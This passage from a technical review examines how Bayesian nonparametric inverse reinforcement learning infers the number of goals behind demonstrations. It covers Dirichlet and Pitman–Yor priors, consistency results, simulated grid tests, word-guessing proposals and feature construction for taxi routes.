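An EM fit with K = 3 gives a researcher three reward functions to name and plot. This makes it easy to ask when each mouse was looking for water, or whether SWIRL and PRISM found the same goals. In a nonparametric sampler, the number and order of clusters can change between iterations, so averaging "cluster 2" over the run may mix the water goal with the home goal. The researcher has to match the clusters first, or report quantities that do not depend on labels, such as the probability that two trajectories share a goal. However, the sampler also gives a probability for each number of goals, while a search over K usually gives a single value of K.

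Leaving K open also requires a base distribution G0. A reward function in PRISM's maze model has 508 values, one for each of four actions at 127 nodes. With so many, draws from a broad G0 will rarely produce a useful new goal, as in DPM-BIRL. A narrower G0, such as one that puts a high reward on a single node, would make good proposals more common. But it would also rule out goals such as exploring, so the researcher would have to assume what form goals take instead of how many there are.

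The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that new goals may appear. A model with a fixed set of goals has to assign new behaviour to one of them. If a mouse started visiting one dead end to build a nest, a model with three goals might label its route as exploring, and the error would be hard to notice because exploring mice take such routes too. Held-out data are also unlikely to reveal the error, because in both studies the test trajectories came from the same recordings as the training data and so probably contained the same goals.

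Sheng and colleagues object that nonparametric methods scale poorly, but neither they nor Ke and colleagues tested one. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) directly compares a nonparametric method with a finite mixture on a simpler kind of preference data. Its model groups people by how they rank items. Each cluster has a consensus ranking, and its members' rankings vary around it. In simulations, the Dirichlet-process version performed well at recovering the correct number of clusters compared with the finite mixture, which requires choosing the number after fitting. Rankings are easier to cluster than reward functions because calculating how well a cluster explains someone's choices does not require solving a decision problem.

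## Whether the inferred number of goals can be trusted

The mice's goals can't be observed directly, so nobody knows whether K = 3 was right for the maze. With simulated demonstrators, the true number of goals is known because the researcher chooses them. In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath used simulated demonstrators to test their reimplementation of DPM-BIRL.

### A test with known goals

The test uses a 10 × 10 grid with coloured objects. Sixteen yes-or-no features record the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects to each cell, so a reward function is a list of 16 weights. One type of demonstrator prefers to be near red objects and away from blue ones, and the other has the opposite preferences. Each type produced ten demonstrations of 20 steps. With α = 5, the sampler ended a 500-round run with two clusters and every demonstration in the right one. Under the prior alone,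 the expected number of clusters for 20 demonstrations is about 8.5, so the data had a strong effect on the count.

Katupilla and Lakshminath score groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and averages 0 for random ones:

index = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs of demonstrations that share a cluster in both the true and the inferred grouping. M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster in the true grouping and the number that share one in the inferred grouping. E is the average value of S for random groupings with the same cluster sizes.

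For example, 20 demonstrations form 190 pairs. If the demonstrations belong to two true groups of ten, 90 of those pairs fall within a group. Suppose the program finds one group but splits the other into two clusters of five. Its clusters contain 45 + 10 + 10 = 65 pairs, and each pair comes from a single true group. Then S = 65, M = 77.5 and E = 90 × 65/190 ≈ 30.8, so the index is 0.73.

After 300 rounds with the same settings, the sampler had three clusters and an index of 0.458. This is lower than any score that could result from splitting one group in two, so at least one cluster must have contained both types.

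The table shows how the 300-round results varied with α. The second column is the expected number of clusters under the prior.

| α | Expected clusters | Clusters found | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 0.547 |

The inferred number of goals hardly changes, although the number expected under the prior triples. This is weak evidence that α doesn't matter, because all five runs used the same random seed. The first three also had identical reward errors, so they probably got stuck in the same place. The count is also a poor guide to the grouping here, since α = 7 gave a worse count than α = 5 but a better grouping.

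The index was 0.458 after 300 rounds and 1.000 after 500, but 0.800 after only 100 rounds in a separate timing test. Katupilla and Lakshminath say that the 500-round run settled on two clusters by about round 250, which is hard to reconcile with three clusters at round 300 unless the runs used different seeds. A perfect grouping at the end of one run also does not give the posterior probability that there are two goals.

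They then added a third type of demonstrator, which likes black objects and dislikes green ones. The index was 0.58 on the original grid and 0.48 on a second grid. They state that the sampler found three clusters in every run, but also that on the second grid it kept merging the blue and black types and had three clusters only between rounds 150 and 250. The scores don't settle which statement is right, because a program that grouped the red type perfectly and never separated the other two would score 0.55.

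Much of the difficulty came from the grids. The original grid had no blue objects, so a preference for blue and against red amounted to avoiding red. Of 20 other random grids, only one had red, blue and black objects, and even there the blue and black types behaved too similarly. Raising α as high as 15 on the original grid did not help.

Software can also inflate the count. In a parallel version of the sampler, each processor updates its own copy of the reward functions, and the program treats two copies as different clusters if they differ by more than a millionth. With 16 processors, the program reported 16 to 18 clusters for two types of demonstrator.

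### Correct groups with poor reward functions

The run with the perfect grouping inferred poor reward functions. Its reward error was 1.355, measured as the distance from each true weight vector to the nearest inferred one, after scaling both to length 1, averaged over the two types. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so an error of 1.355 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.08, or an angle of about 85°. Two unrelated vectors at right angles would be 1.414 apart.

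A baseline that learned one reward function for everybody had a lower error (1.194), and the 300-round run with the wrong grouping had an even lower error (1.054). These numbers are hard to reconcile with Katupilla and Lakshminath's claim that the sampler recovered the red and blue weights accurately.

Some of the error may come from the measure. If every cell has exactly one nearest colour, adding 1 to all eight nearest-colour weights adds 1 to the reward everywhere, which changes the direction of the weight vector but not the behaviour. Choi and Kim's measure, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward function, avoids this problem. Also, if the two-type test used the original grid, no demonstration could have revealed the weight on blue.

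### Why small extra clusters persist

A longer run helps if the sampler has not converged, but not if the posterior itself gives the wrong number of goals. Statisticians call a model consistent for the number of clusters if the posterior probability of the true number tends to 1 as the data grow. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that a Dirichlet-process mixture can be inconsistent even when all the data come from one normal distribution and the model assumes normal clusters with the correct variance. As the data grow, the posterior probability that there is one cluster tends to 0.

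Suppose n drives share one goal and α = 1. The prior probability of a single cluster is 1/n. The prior probability that one particular drive has its own cluster while the rest share another is 1/(n(n − 1)), but any of the n drives could be the lone one, so the total is 1/(n − 1). With 1,000 drives, the prior gives 1/1,000 to one cluster and 1/999 to one cluster plus a lone drive. Adding more drives never makes the single cluster the more probable of the two under this prior.

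The likelihood does not rule out extra goals either. In the motorway example, suppose every driver takes the fast lane 95% of the time, and G0 makes every fast-lane probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. A drive with ten fast-lane choices has probability 0.60 under the shared reward function and 0.09 averaged over G0, so giving it its own reward function multiplies the likelihood by 0.15. But about one drive in 1,000 has four slow-lane choices out of ten, and giving one of those its own reward function multiplies the likelihood by 94. The average factor over all the drives that this goal produces is exactly 1, because the probabilities of all possible drives add up to 1 both under the shared reward function and when averaged over G0.

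With enough data, the posterior odds of exactly one drive sitting alone in an extra cluster, against no extra cluster, therefore approach α, which is 1 here. An extra cluster of two drives adds half as much, a cluster of three adds a third, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the probability of exactly one cluster falls to zero.

Drives with three or more slow-lane choices make up about 1% of all drives but contribute 73% of that average. When demonstrations are longer, the drives that contribute most of the average are even rarer, so it can take a vast data set for the problem to appear in full.

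Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that the posterior probability of the true number of components does not tend to 1 as data accumulate if two conditions hold. The first concerns the prior over groupings, and every Dirichlet process with a fixed α meets it. The second is that, for some constant c and a share of the data that does not shrink to zero, joining a cluster makes an item at most c times as probable as it would be alone. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the result to other priors.

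This theorem applies to DPM-BIRL with a fixed α if the demonstrations have a fixed length and the grid is finite. There are then finitely many possible demonstrations, and each has a positive probability when averaged over G0 because the softmax likelihood gives every available action a positive probability. This satisfies the second condition.

The theorem may restrict the posterior very little, because c can be enormous. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, a demonstration may have an average probability of around one in a trillion, and the theorem would then allow the posterior to come within about a trillionth of certainty. The theorem also doesn't cover models with transitions between goals, so it cannot explain why NPBRS found about eight skills when there were three.

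*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) shows that the extra clusters hold few items when K groups produced the data and α is fixed and large enough. The number of clusters still grows with the logarithm of n, the number of items, but the share of items outside the K main clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 items. The proof requires groups that differ only in location, such as normal distributions with different means, so it does not extend to softmax likelihoods.

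This suggests ignoring tiny clusters when counting goals, as many researchers already do. Miller and Harrison object that doing so abandons the model without replacing it. In practice, it can also miss a goal that has only just appeared, like the mouse's nest-building, because such a goal forms a tiny cluster too.

### Putting a prior on α

The theorem assumes a fixed α, but many users give α a prior and infer it. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can restore consistency. As more data arrive without new groups appearing, the posterior for α moves towards zero, which makes extra clusters less probable.

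The prior odds of each extra cluster fall slowly, in proportion to 1/log n, so going from 1,000 drives to 1,000,000 only halves them.

The conditions are also strict:

- The prior on α must behave like a power of α near zero and must not favour large values too much. In one worked example, the proof needs a gamma prior with a rate of at least 38. With a shape of 1, that means an average α of 0.026.
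- The groups must differ only in location, and each must have a bounded range.
- The ranges of different groups must not overlap.
- The model must have exactly the right shape for each group.

Softmax likelihoods fail the third condition because they give every drive a nonzero probability under every goal, so the positive result does not apply to DPM-BIRL with a prior on α. The negative theorem does not apply either, as *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes for Dirichlet-process mixtures in general. Whether such a model would eventually find the right number of goals is an open question.

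Linero (2026) warns in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* that a flat prior over all positive values of α does not give a valid posterior. When α is huge, the model puts every drive in its own cluster. That grouping still explains the data to some extent, so the posterior weight does not fall to zero as α increases, and its integral over α is infinite.

Even a proper prior on α can have a large effect on the count. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) compares five priors using 500 people's answers to a vocabulary checklist. A prior with a mean of 25 clusters gave a posterior mean of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 5 to 20. Priors with lower means gave lower counts, but the estimates of each person's ability barely changed.

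### Putting a prior on the number of goals

Someone who believes there is a fixed but unknown number of goals, K, can put a prior on K directly. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) studies this model. It draws K from any chosen distribution, draws the K goals' shares from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter γ, and draws each goal from G0. The number of goals has no upper limit set in advance, but it does not keep growing with the data.

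They show that this model has its own restaurant rule. When drive n arrives and there are already t clusters, it

- joins a cluster of nₖ drives with weight nₖ + γ, or
- opens a new cluster with weight γ × Vₙ(t + 1)/Vₙ(t).

The quantity Vₙ(t) depends only on the prior for K, and a program can compute it in advance:

Vₙ(t) = ∑ₖ P(K = k) × k(k − 1)…(k − t + 1) / [γk(γk + 1)…(γk + n − 1)]

The table compares the two rules when the earlier drives occupy two clusters. The model with a prior on K here uses γ = 1 and P(K = k) = 0.1 × 0.9^(k − 1).

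| | Dirichlet process, α = 1 | Prior on K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive 100 opens a third cluster | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Drive 1,000 opens a third cluster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 185,000 |
| If 100 drives form two clusters, one is a lone drive | 20% | 2% |

With a prior on K, the chance of a new cluster falls roughly in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n, so the number of clusters levels off. The last row of the table matters more for the lone-drive problem. Given the number of clusters, the Dirichlet process strongly favours uneven sizes, whereas the model with a prior on K and γ = 1 makes all combinations of sizes equally probable.

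Miller and Harrison compared the models on simulated data from three overlapping normal distributions, with 50 to 1,000 points. The model with a prior on K concentrated on three clusters, while the Dirichlet process kept adding small extra ones, even with a prior on α. Both models gave nearly the same estimate of the overall data distribution.

Nobile proved in 1994 that a model with a prior on K is consistent under two main conditions. The likelihood must be exactly right, and different mixtures must produce different distributions of data. Even then, the guarantee does not cover sets of parameter values with zero prior probability. Under a normal prior, these include reward functions with weights of exactly zero, such as those of the demonstrators who care only about red and blue.

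The second condition limits how many goals can be inferred. Suppose each drive consists of ten independent choices between two lanes, and each goal is a probability of taking the fast lane. The data then provide at most ten independent numbers, the shares of drives with 1, 2, …, 10 fast-lane choices. A mixture of K goals has 2K − 1 unknowns: K probabilities and K − 1 shares. The data can therefore determine a mixture of five goals, which has nine unknowns, but not a mixture of six, which has eleven, even with infinitely many drives.

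DPM-BIRL's sampler could use this prior with different probabilities for proposing clusters. However, moving one drive at a time would be slower than before, because a new cluster has to start small and the prior disfavours small clusters. Miller and Harrison recommend adding split and merge moves, which NPBRS also uses.

### When the likelihood is wrong

Real people do not follow the softmax rule exactly, which can make the inferred number of goals unreliable under a prior on K too. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of groups can tend to zero as data accumulate, because the model keeps adding groups to correct the shape. An upper limit on K does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically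 settles on the limit.

The theorem requires that the model can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely by using more groups, but never match it exactly. It also requires some regularity conditions and that different mixtures always give different distributions. Softmax mixtures fail this last requirement on a finite grid with demonstrations of fixed length, as the lane example shows. The inferred number of goals therefore need not grow forever, but it can still grow far beyond the true number.

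In simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted mixtures of normal distributions to between 50 and 10,000 points. When the groups were normal, the posterior settled on the right number of groups. When the groups had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. In measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells but more and more types as the researchers added cells, so a correct number from a small sample may be luck.

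Habits could have the same effect on inferred goals. Suppose a driver has no lane preference, picks a lane at random on joining the motorway, and then repeats the previous choice 95% of the time. A drive with ten fast-lane choices in a row has a probability of 0.5 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.32. A single indifferent reward function with independent choices gives this drive a probability of 0.001, while two reward functions, one for each lane, give it 0.30. The model will infer two goals where there is only a habit, and more drives will strengthen that inference. Drives that switch lanes halfway may add a third goal. If the state recorded the current lane, a single reward function with a penalty for changing lanes could explain all these drives.

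### Reward functions that no prior can separate

Some errors in the inferred number of goals would remain even with a perfect likelihood and unlimited data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that if two reward functions lead to the same policy, they produce demonstrations with the same distribution, so no method can distinguish them using demonstrations alone.

Potential shaping, described earlier, turns any reward function into infinitely many others that produce the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that produce a given policy in the maximum-entropy model of behaviour.

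Suppose two drivers have different reward functions, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Compared with the first driver, the second gains an extra 9 on arriving at a petrol station, loses 1 for each step spent waiting and loses 10 on leaving. With discounting, these changes cancel out over time, so both drivers make the same choices everywhere and every demonstration is equally probable under either reward function. The demonstrations therefore provide no evidence for two reward functions over one, and changing α or the prior on K would only change the assumption about how many there are.

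Restricting the allowed reward functions until only one fits each behaviour, for example by limiting them to a few features, makes the count depend on the restriction. It makes more sense to count goals that lead to different behaviour. This count still depends on the setting, because two goals that produce the same behaviour in one place may produce different behaviour in another. On the grid without blue objects, a demonstrator who avoids red behaves just like one who avoids red and likes blue.

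Counting behaviours can overstate the number of goals. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts "behavioral modes", so a person who pursues one intention with two strategies can count as having two intentions. This may suit a robot that has to copy both strategies, but not someone who wants to know how many goals the person had.

### Checking a count

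Running several chains from very different starting points is a useful check before interpreting a count. For example, one chain could start with all the demonstrations in a single cluster and another with each demonstration in its own. If the chains differ on which pairs of demonstrations share a goal, the sampler needs longer runs or better moves. Comparing pairs works better than comparing counts because two chains can both have three clusters with different members.

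The analysis should also try several values of α, or several proper priors on it, and report the prior expected number of clusters under each. If the posterior count changes with the prior expectation, the data provide little information about the number of goals. Agreement across values of α is reassuring only if the chains had converged, and the chains run by Katupilla and Lakshminath probably had not.

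Simulated data with a known K can show how strongly an inferred count supports one number of goals over another. The researcher should simulate in the same environment, with the same number and length of demonstrations as the real data. If the program reports two goals in 90 of 100 data sets that have two, but also in 30 of 100 that have one, a report of two goals favours two over one by a likelihood ratio of only 3 to 1. Some of the simulated demonstrators should have habits or varying levels of care, because a test in which everyone follows the softmax rule cannot reveal the problem that Cai and colleagues describe.

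Fitting the model to a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it can show whether the inferred number of goals grows faster than the prior predicts. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, the expected number of clusters rises by about 0.7 each time the number of demonstrations doubles. If the inferred number rises much faster than that, either the demonstrators keep showing new goals or the model is adding goals to compensate for a poor likelihood.

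Prediction is the most useful test when the aim is to help or imitate someone. The program can infer a goal from the first half of each new demonstration and predict the second half. Linero suggests choosing α by a held-out score in a related model, which could also work here. To test whether two clusters should stay separate, the researcher can merge them, refit the reward function and see whether the predictions get worse. If the predictions don't get worse, the clusters may still differ in other situations, so the best place to repeat the test is one where their reward functions lead to different actions, such as a grid with some blue objects.

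## Goals that vary continuously or never repeat

Checking the number of goals makes sense only if there is a correct number. Suppose drivers' preferred motorway speeds vary continuously between 90 and 130 km/h, and no two drivers want exactly the same speed. Every drive then has its own goal, so the true number of goals equals the number of drives.

### Similar goals that are never equal

The Dirichlet process gives any two drives identical reward functions with probability 1/(1 + α), even if G0 is continuous. A large α makes repeats rare, but then the model pools little information across drives. At α = 99, two drives match with probability 1%, and the expected number of clusters for 100 drives is about 69. On average, half of the drives would be alone in their cluster, so the model would learn each of those goals from a single drive.

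With a smaller α, the model divides the speeds into bins. Suppose each speed measurement varies around the driver's preferred speed with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The average of n independent measurements has a standard error of 10/√n. If one cluster can cover drives within two standard errors of its centre, the 40 km/h range needs about 2 clusters with 4 measurements per drive, 10 with 100 measurements, and 100 with 10,000. The model therefore infers more goals from longer recordings, even though the drivers' preferences are the same.

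The boundaries between bins are also arbitrary. Drivers who prefer 109 and 111 km/h may end up in different clusters while drivers who prefer 111 and 114 share one, and another run of the sampler may put the boundary elsewhere. This affects the inferred number of goals more than it affects predictions, because a narrow bin's reward function is nearly right for every driver in it, and averaging over many groupings smooths out the boundaries. The main loss is that each bin's reward function is estimated only from that bin's drives, although drivers in the next bin want almost the same thing.

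Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use a prior that lets goals be similar without being equal. Every task m has its own reward function Rₘ, and all the tasks draw their reward functions from the same unknown distribution ψ:

ψ ~ η, then Rₘ ~ ψ for each task m

Here η is a prior over distributions, and the program infers ψ along with the reward functions. In the motorway example, it might learn that preferred speeds average 110 km/h with a standard deviation of 5. If a new drive averages 120 km/h with a standard error of 5, the two sources are equally precise, and the best estimate of the driver's preference is halfway between them, at 115. A Dirichlet process would give the driver either the speed of an existing cluster or a new speed estimated from that drive and G0 alone.

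For a finite set of states, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf treat a reward function as a division of a total reward of 1 among the states, and ψ is a Dirichlet distribution over these divisions. Unlike a Dirichlet process over tasks, this prior has no discrete layer, so two tasks have zero probability of sharing a reward function. The model also draws a separate confidence parameter β for each task, which DPM-BIRL does not.

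Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the hierarchical model on randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. The alternatives included a flat model, which assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward function. With 20 tasks, the flat model found policies that outperformed the demonstrator's own, and the hierarchical model did clearly better still. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model improved while the flat one slowly got worse. The test suits the hierarchical model, because the true reward functions came from a hierarchy of the same kind. They did not compare it with a model that clusters tasks.

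They call the softmax rule awkward and hard to justify, and also propose a version without it. This version uses a prior on how much value the demonstrator's policy loses compared with the best policy. It samples policies that fit the demonstration, then gives higher probability to reward functions under which those policies lose less value. In a small test with five states, it learned more efficiently than the softmax version when the demonstration was long.

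A single shared distribution can hide real groups. If half the drivers prefer about 100 km/h and half about 125, a normal distribution for ψ peaks at 112.5, a speed that hardly anyone wants. One could instead give each cluster a centre and a spread, then draw each drive's speed from its cluster. Each cluster would then represent a driving style instead of an exact goal. The number of clusters would also depend on the shape the modeller assumes for a style, and Cai and colleagues showed that even a slightly wrong shape can inflate it.

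### The cost of a large goal space

Even when goals do repeat, there may be a great many of them. Suppose there are N possible goals and G0 gives each a probability of 1/N. A drive can join a cluster of ten or open a new cluster with some particular goal g. With α = 1, the two options have these weights:

- 10 × P(drive | the existing cluster's goal)
- (1/N) × P(drive | g)

The new goal must therefore make the drive at least 10N times as probable as the existing goal does. The table shows how many actions this takes if each action is three times as probable under g.

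| Possible goals, N | Likelihood ratio needed | Actions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 15 |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 28 |

Someone who favours large goal spaces can reply that the number of actions grows only with log N, so a goal space ten times larger requires about two more.

However, the number of possible goals, N, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a reward function has d weights and each can take ten values, N is 10^d, and each extra weight requires about two more actions of evidence. The reward functions in PRISM's maze model have 508 values. If each counts as a weight, inferring a new reward function would take 1,067 actions, more than twice the length of a 500-move trajectory.

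That figure is too pessimistic, because most of the 508 values have little effect on any one trajectory. Reward functions that differ only in those values explain the trajectory equally well, so their probabilities add up. If only 20 of the values matter, about 44 actions are enough. The same reasoning applies to a continuous G0, where no single reward function has positive probability. The result then depends on the share of G0 that falls on reward functions that explain the drive well, and this share shrinks with every weight that matters.

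Finding the new goal can be much harder than justifying it. With a million possible goals, 15 actions provide enough evidence for the right one, but a sampler that draws goals from G0 without using the actions needs about a million draws to find it.

### Proposing goals from the evidence

People rarely guess goals at random. If a friend boils a kettle, we think of tea at once and never consider thousands of other possibilities. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, models this with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word before it is complete. The word can be any three- to eight-letter English word that the blocks can spell, so each round has between 145 and 807 possibilities.

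The model keeps a small set of up to N candidate words (N now being the number of candidates in memory) and updates it after each action:

1. Propose N new words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics about which letters tend to follow each other.
2. Give each new word a weight equal to its prior probability, times the probability of all the actions so far under that word, divided by the probability of proposing it.
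3. Multiply the weight of each older candidate by the probability of the latest action under that word.
4. Resample the whole set in proportion to the weights, keeping N candidates.

The division in the second step keeps the proposals from distorting the answer. If the letter statistics produce one word ten times as often as another, each proposal of the first word counts a tenth as much.

The action probabilities come from a planner and a softmax rule, as in inverse reinforcement learning. They help rule out words that fit the letters but not the behaviour. Suppose someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", so that "pink" looks likely, and then puts "t" on top of the "p" block. The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but someone spelling that word would not have covered the "p". This action is therefore improbable under "pink", and the word soon drops out of the set.

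Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with exact inference over every possible word and with the proposals alone. The table shows results for the faster of their two planner settings.

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability given to the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Proposals and planning, N = 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
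| Proposals and planning, N = 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals alone, N = 50 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

Surprisingly, the approximation beat exact inference. This is likely because a small sample keeps some of the proposals' bias towards words that complete the visible letters, and those words were often right in this game. Inference with two candidates also took about a ninetieth of the time of exact inference, although single runs varied a lot.

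The researchers also asked 100 people to play, each seeing 8 of 16 rounds. They measured how much the distribution of people's guesses overlapped with each model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference 0.31, and the proposals alone between 0.30 and 0.32. Guesses from two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so none of the models fully explains people's guesses. The combined method most clearly beat the proposals alone in rounds like the "pink" example, where the actions ruled out a tempting word.

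Its weakness showed in a round where the word was "chump". The early letters suggested "jump" and "hump", and most people did not think of "chump" until the last move. The model with two candidates also missed it, while exact inference gave it a substantial probability two moves earlier. If each draw has a 1% chance of proposing the right goal, two draws after each of six actions have an 11% chance of including it, and 50 draws after each action have a 95% chance.

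The method infers one goal at a time and does not learn which goals recur, but a sampler for DPM-BIRL could use its proposals. The sampler would draw a new cluster's reward function from a distribution q that depends on the drive, then multiply the acceptance ratio by G0(r)/q(r) to correct for drawing from q instead of G0. If q produces the right goal once in 100 draws instead of once in a million, the sampler needs about 100 draws to find it. The posterior stays the same, so a new goal still needs 15 actions of evidence.

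Reducing that requirement takes a more informative G0. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based their prior on how often words occur in English, so their model needs less evidence to infer a common word than a rare one. The model matched people best when they flattened these frequencies considerably. People playing a word game expect a broader range of words than everyday language contains.

### When new goals keep appearing

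The Dirichlet process also assumes that new goals quickly become rare. This may suit a driver who alternates between home, work and a few shops, but a taxi driver's passengers keep naming new addresses. The expected number of goals under the prior grows only as α log n, which may be far too low for the taxi driver.

The Pitman–Yor process adds a discount parameter d, which is at least 0 and below 1. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Areal Linguistics* (2009) describes it as a change to the seating rule of the Chinese restaurant process. If n drives already occupy K clusters, the next drive

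- joins a cluster of nₖ drives with probability (nₖ − d)/(n + α), or
- opens a new cluster with probability (α + Kd)/(n + α).

With d = 0, this is the Dirichlet process rule. When d is positive, each existing cluster makes a new one more likely. For example, if 100 drives occupy 20 clusters and α = 1, the next drive starts a new cluster with probability 1% under the Dirichlet process and 11% under a Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.5.

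The table shows the expected number of clusters with α = 1.

| Drives | Dirichlet process | Pitman–Yor, d = 0.25 | Pitman–Yor, d = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 69.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 40.1 | 223.7 |

The number of clusters grows as a power law, in proportion to n^d. With d = 0.5, ten times as many drives produce a little over three times as many goals.

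Cluster sizes follow a power law too. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, give a formula for the number of clusters of each size in a large data set. It implies that a fraction d of the clusters have exactly one member and a fraction d(1 − d)/2 have two. With d = 0.5, half of all goals have appeared once and an eighth have appeared twice. Under the Dirichlet process, the expected number of goals that have appeared exactly once stays near α however large the data set. (*Non-Parametric Bayesian Areal Linguistics* gives this number as growing with α log n, but that is the growth of the total number of clusters.)

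Broderick and colleagues list real data that show power-law patterns, including the populations of cities, the words in documents and the number of papers that scientists publish. *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2024) recommends the Pitman–Yor process for natural-language text. None of these examples concerns goals inferred from behaviour. A researcher with records of taxi destinations could check for a power law by plotting the number of distinct destinations against the number of trips on log-log axes. A power law would give a straight line with slope d.

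The Pitman–Yor process is exchangeable, so a DPM-BIRL sampler could use it by changing only the cluster weights. However, it still assumes that goals repeat exactly. Two drives share a goal with probability (1 − d)/(1 + α), which is 25% when α = 1 and d = 0.5, so the process is no more realistic for continuous speeds than the Dirichlet process. One of Miller and Harrison's theorems on inconsistent estimates of the number of clusters also applies to it.

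It also keeps the rich-gets-richer effect. *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering* (2008) studies a prior without this effect, called the uniform process, in which a new item is equally likely to join any existing cluster, whatever its size. The expected number of clusters grows with the square root of the number of items, as in a Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.5. However, the uniform process is not exchangeable, so the order of the drives affects the probability of a grouping.

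### Goals that the features cannot express

Adding clusters cannot help if no reward function in G0 describes what the driver wants. Suppose a driver likes to go fast but slows down near police cars, and the reward function is a weighted sum of two features, "driving fast" and "police nearby". The reward for driving fast instead of slowly is the weight on "driving fast", whether or not police are nearby, so no choice of weights can make the driver prefer speed only when police are absent. To represent this preference, the model needs a third feature, "driving fast and police nearby".

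Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program build such features. The modeller supplies simple yes-or-no features, and the program joins them with "and" and "not". The prior works as follows:

1. Decide which of the supplied features are relevant at all.
2. Assign the relevant features to combinations by the Indian buffet process, which leaves the number of combinations open.
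3. Negate each feature in a combination with probability 0.5.
4. Draw a weight for each combination. The reward is the weighted sum.

Here the Indian buffet process assigns each supplied feature to a subset of combinations, whereas earlier it assigned each demonstration a subset of goals. The sampler proposes adding combinations, removing them, or changing their contents, and accepts each proposal according to how well the resulting reward function explains the demonstrations.

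M supplied features allow at most 3^M distinct combinations, because each feature can appear in a combination, appear negated or be absent. Choi and Kim's simulated highway has 31 features, which allow about 600 trillion combinations.

The driver in that simulation goes as fast as possible but avoids the top two speeds near police. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) had used a similar example. Its method represents the reward as a smooth nonlinear function of the supplied features, so it can also capture the interaction between speed and police, but it does not produce a rule in words. In the highway simulation, it did slightly better than Choi and Kim's method, and both did better than FIRL, an older method that also builds combinations of features.

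On a grid with coloured objects, Choi and Kim's method matched the nonlinear method when the demonstrator acted optimally and outperformed it when the demonstrator sometimes acted at random. In one case, it explained the behaviour with 4 combinations, while FIRL used 21.

They then applied the method to 500 trips by 10 taxis in San Francisco, on a map with 20,531 road segments. The supplied features described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and the angle of each turn. The table shows how well each method predicted trips left out of its training data.

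| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Share of route predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy, supplied features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian, supplied features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian, built features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Constructing features improved on the Bayesian method with supplied features by less than two percentage points, so it accounts for less than half of the gain over the shortest path. But the constructed features are easy to interpret. The strongest one penalises hard left turns, and another penalises most turns on a highway except the soft right that drivers take onto an exit ramp.

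The taxi study also suggests a way to handle goals that never repeat. Most trips had different destinations, so clustering whole reward functions would have pooled little information across trips. Choi and Kim divided each goal into a destination, which could change on every trip, and a set of road preferences, which all the trips shared. The program learned the preferences from all 500 trips, but this was easier than inferring the complete goal because Choi and Kim gave the program every destination.

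The method cannot infer the goal of a driver who takes the coast road for the view unless one of the supplied features distinguishes roads with a view. The method also learns a single set of preferences for everyone. It could in principle serve as G0 in DPM-BIRL, so that each cluster builds its own features, but this would make the space of possible goals far larger and new goals harder to find.

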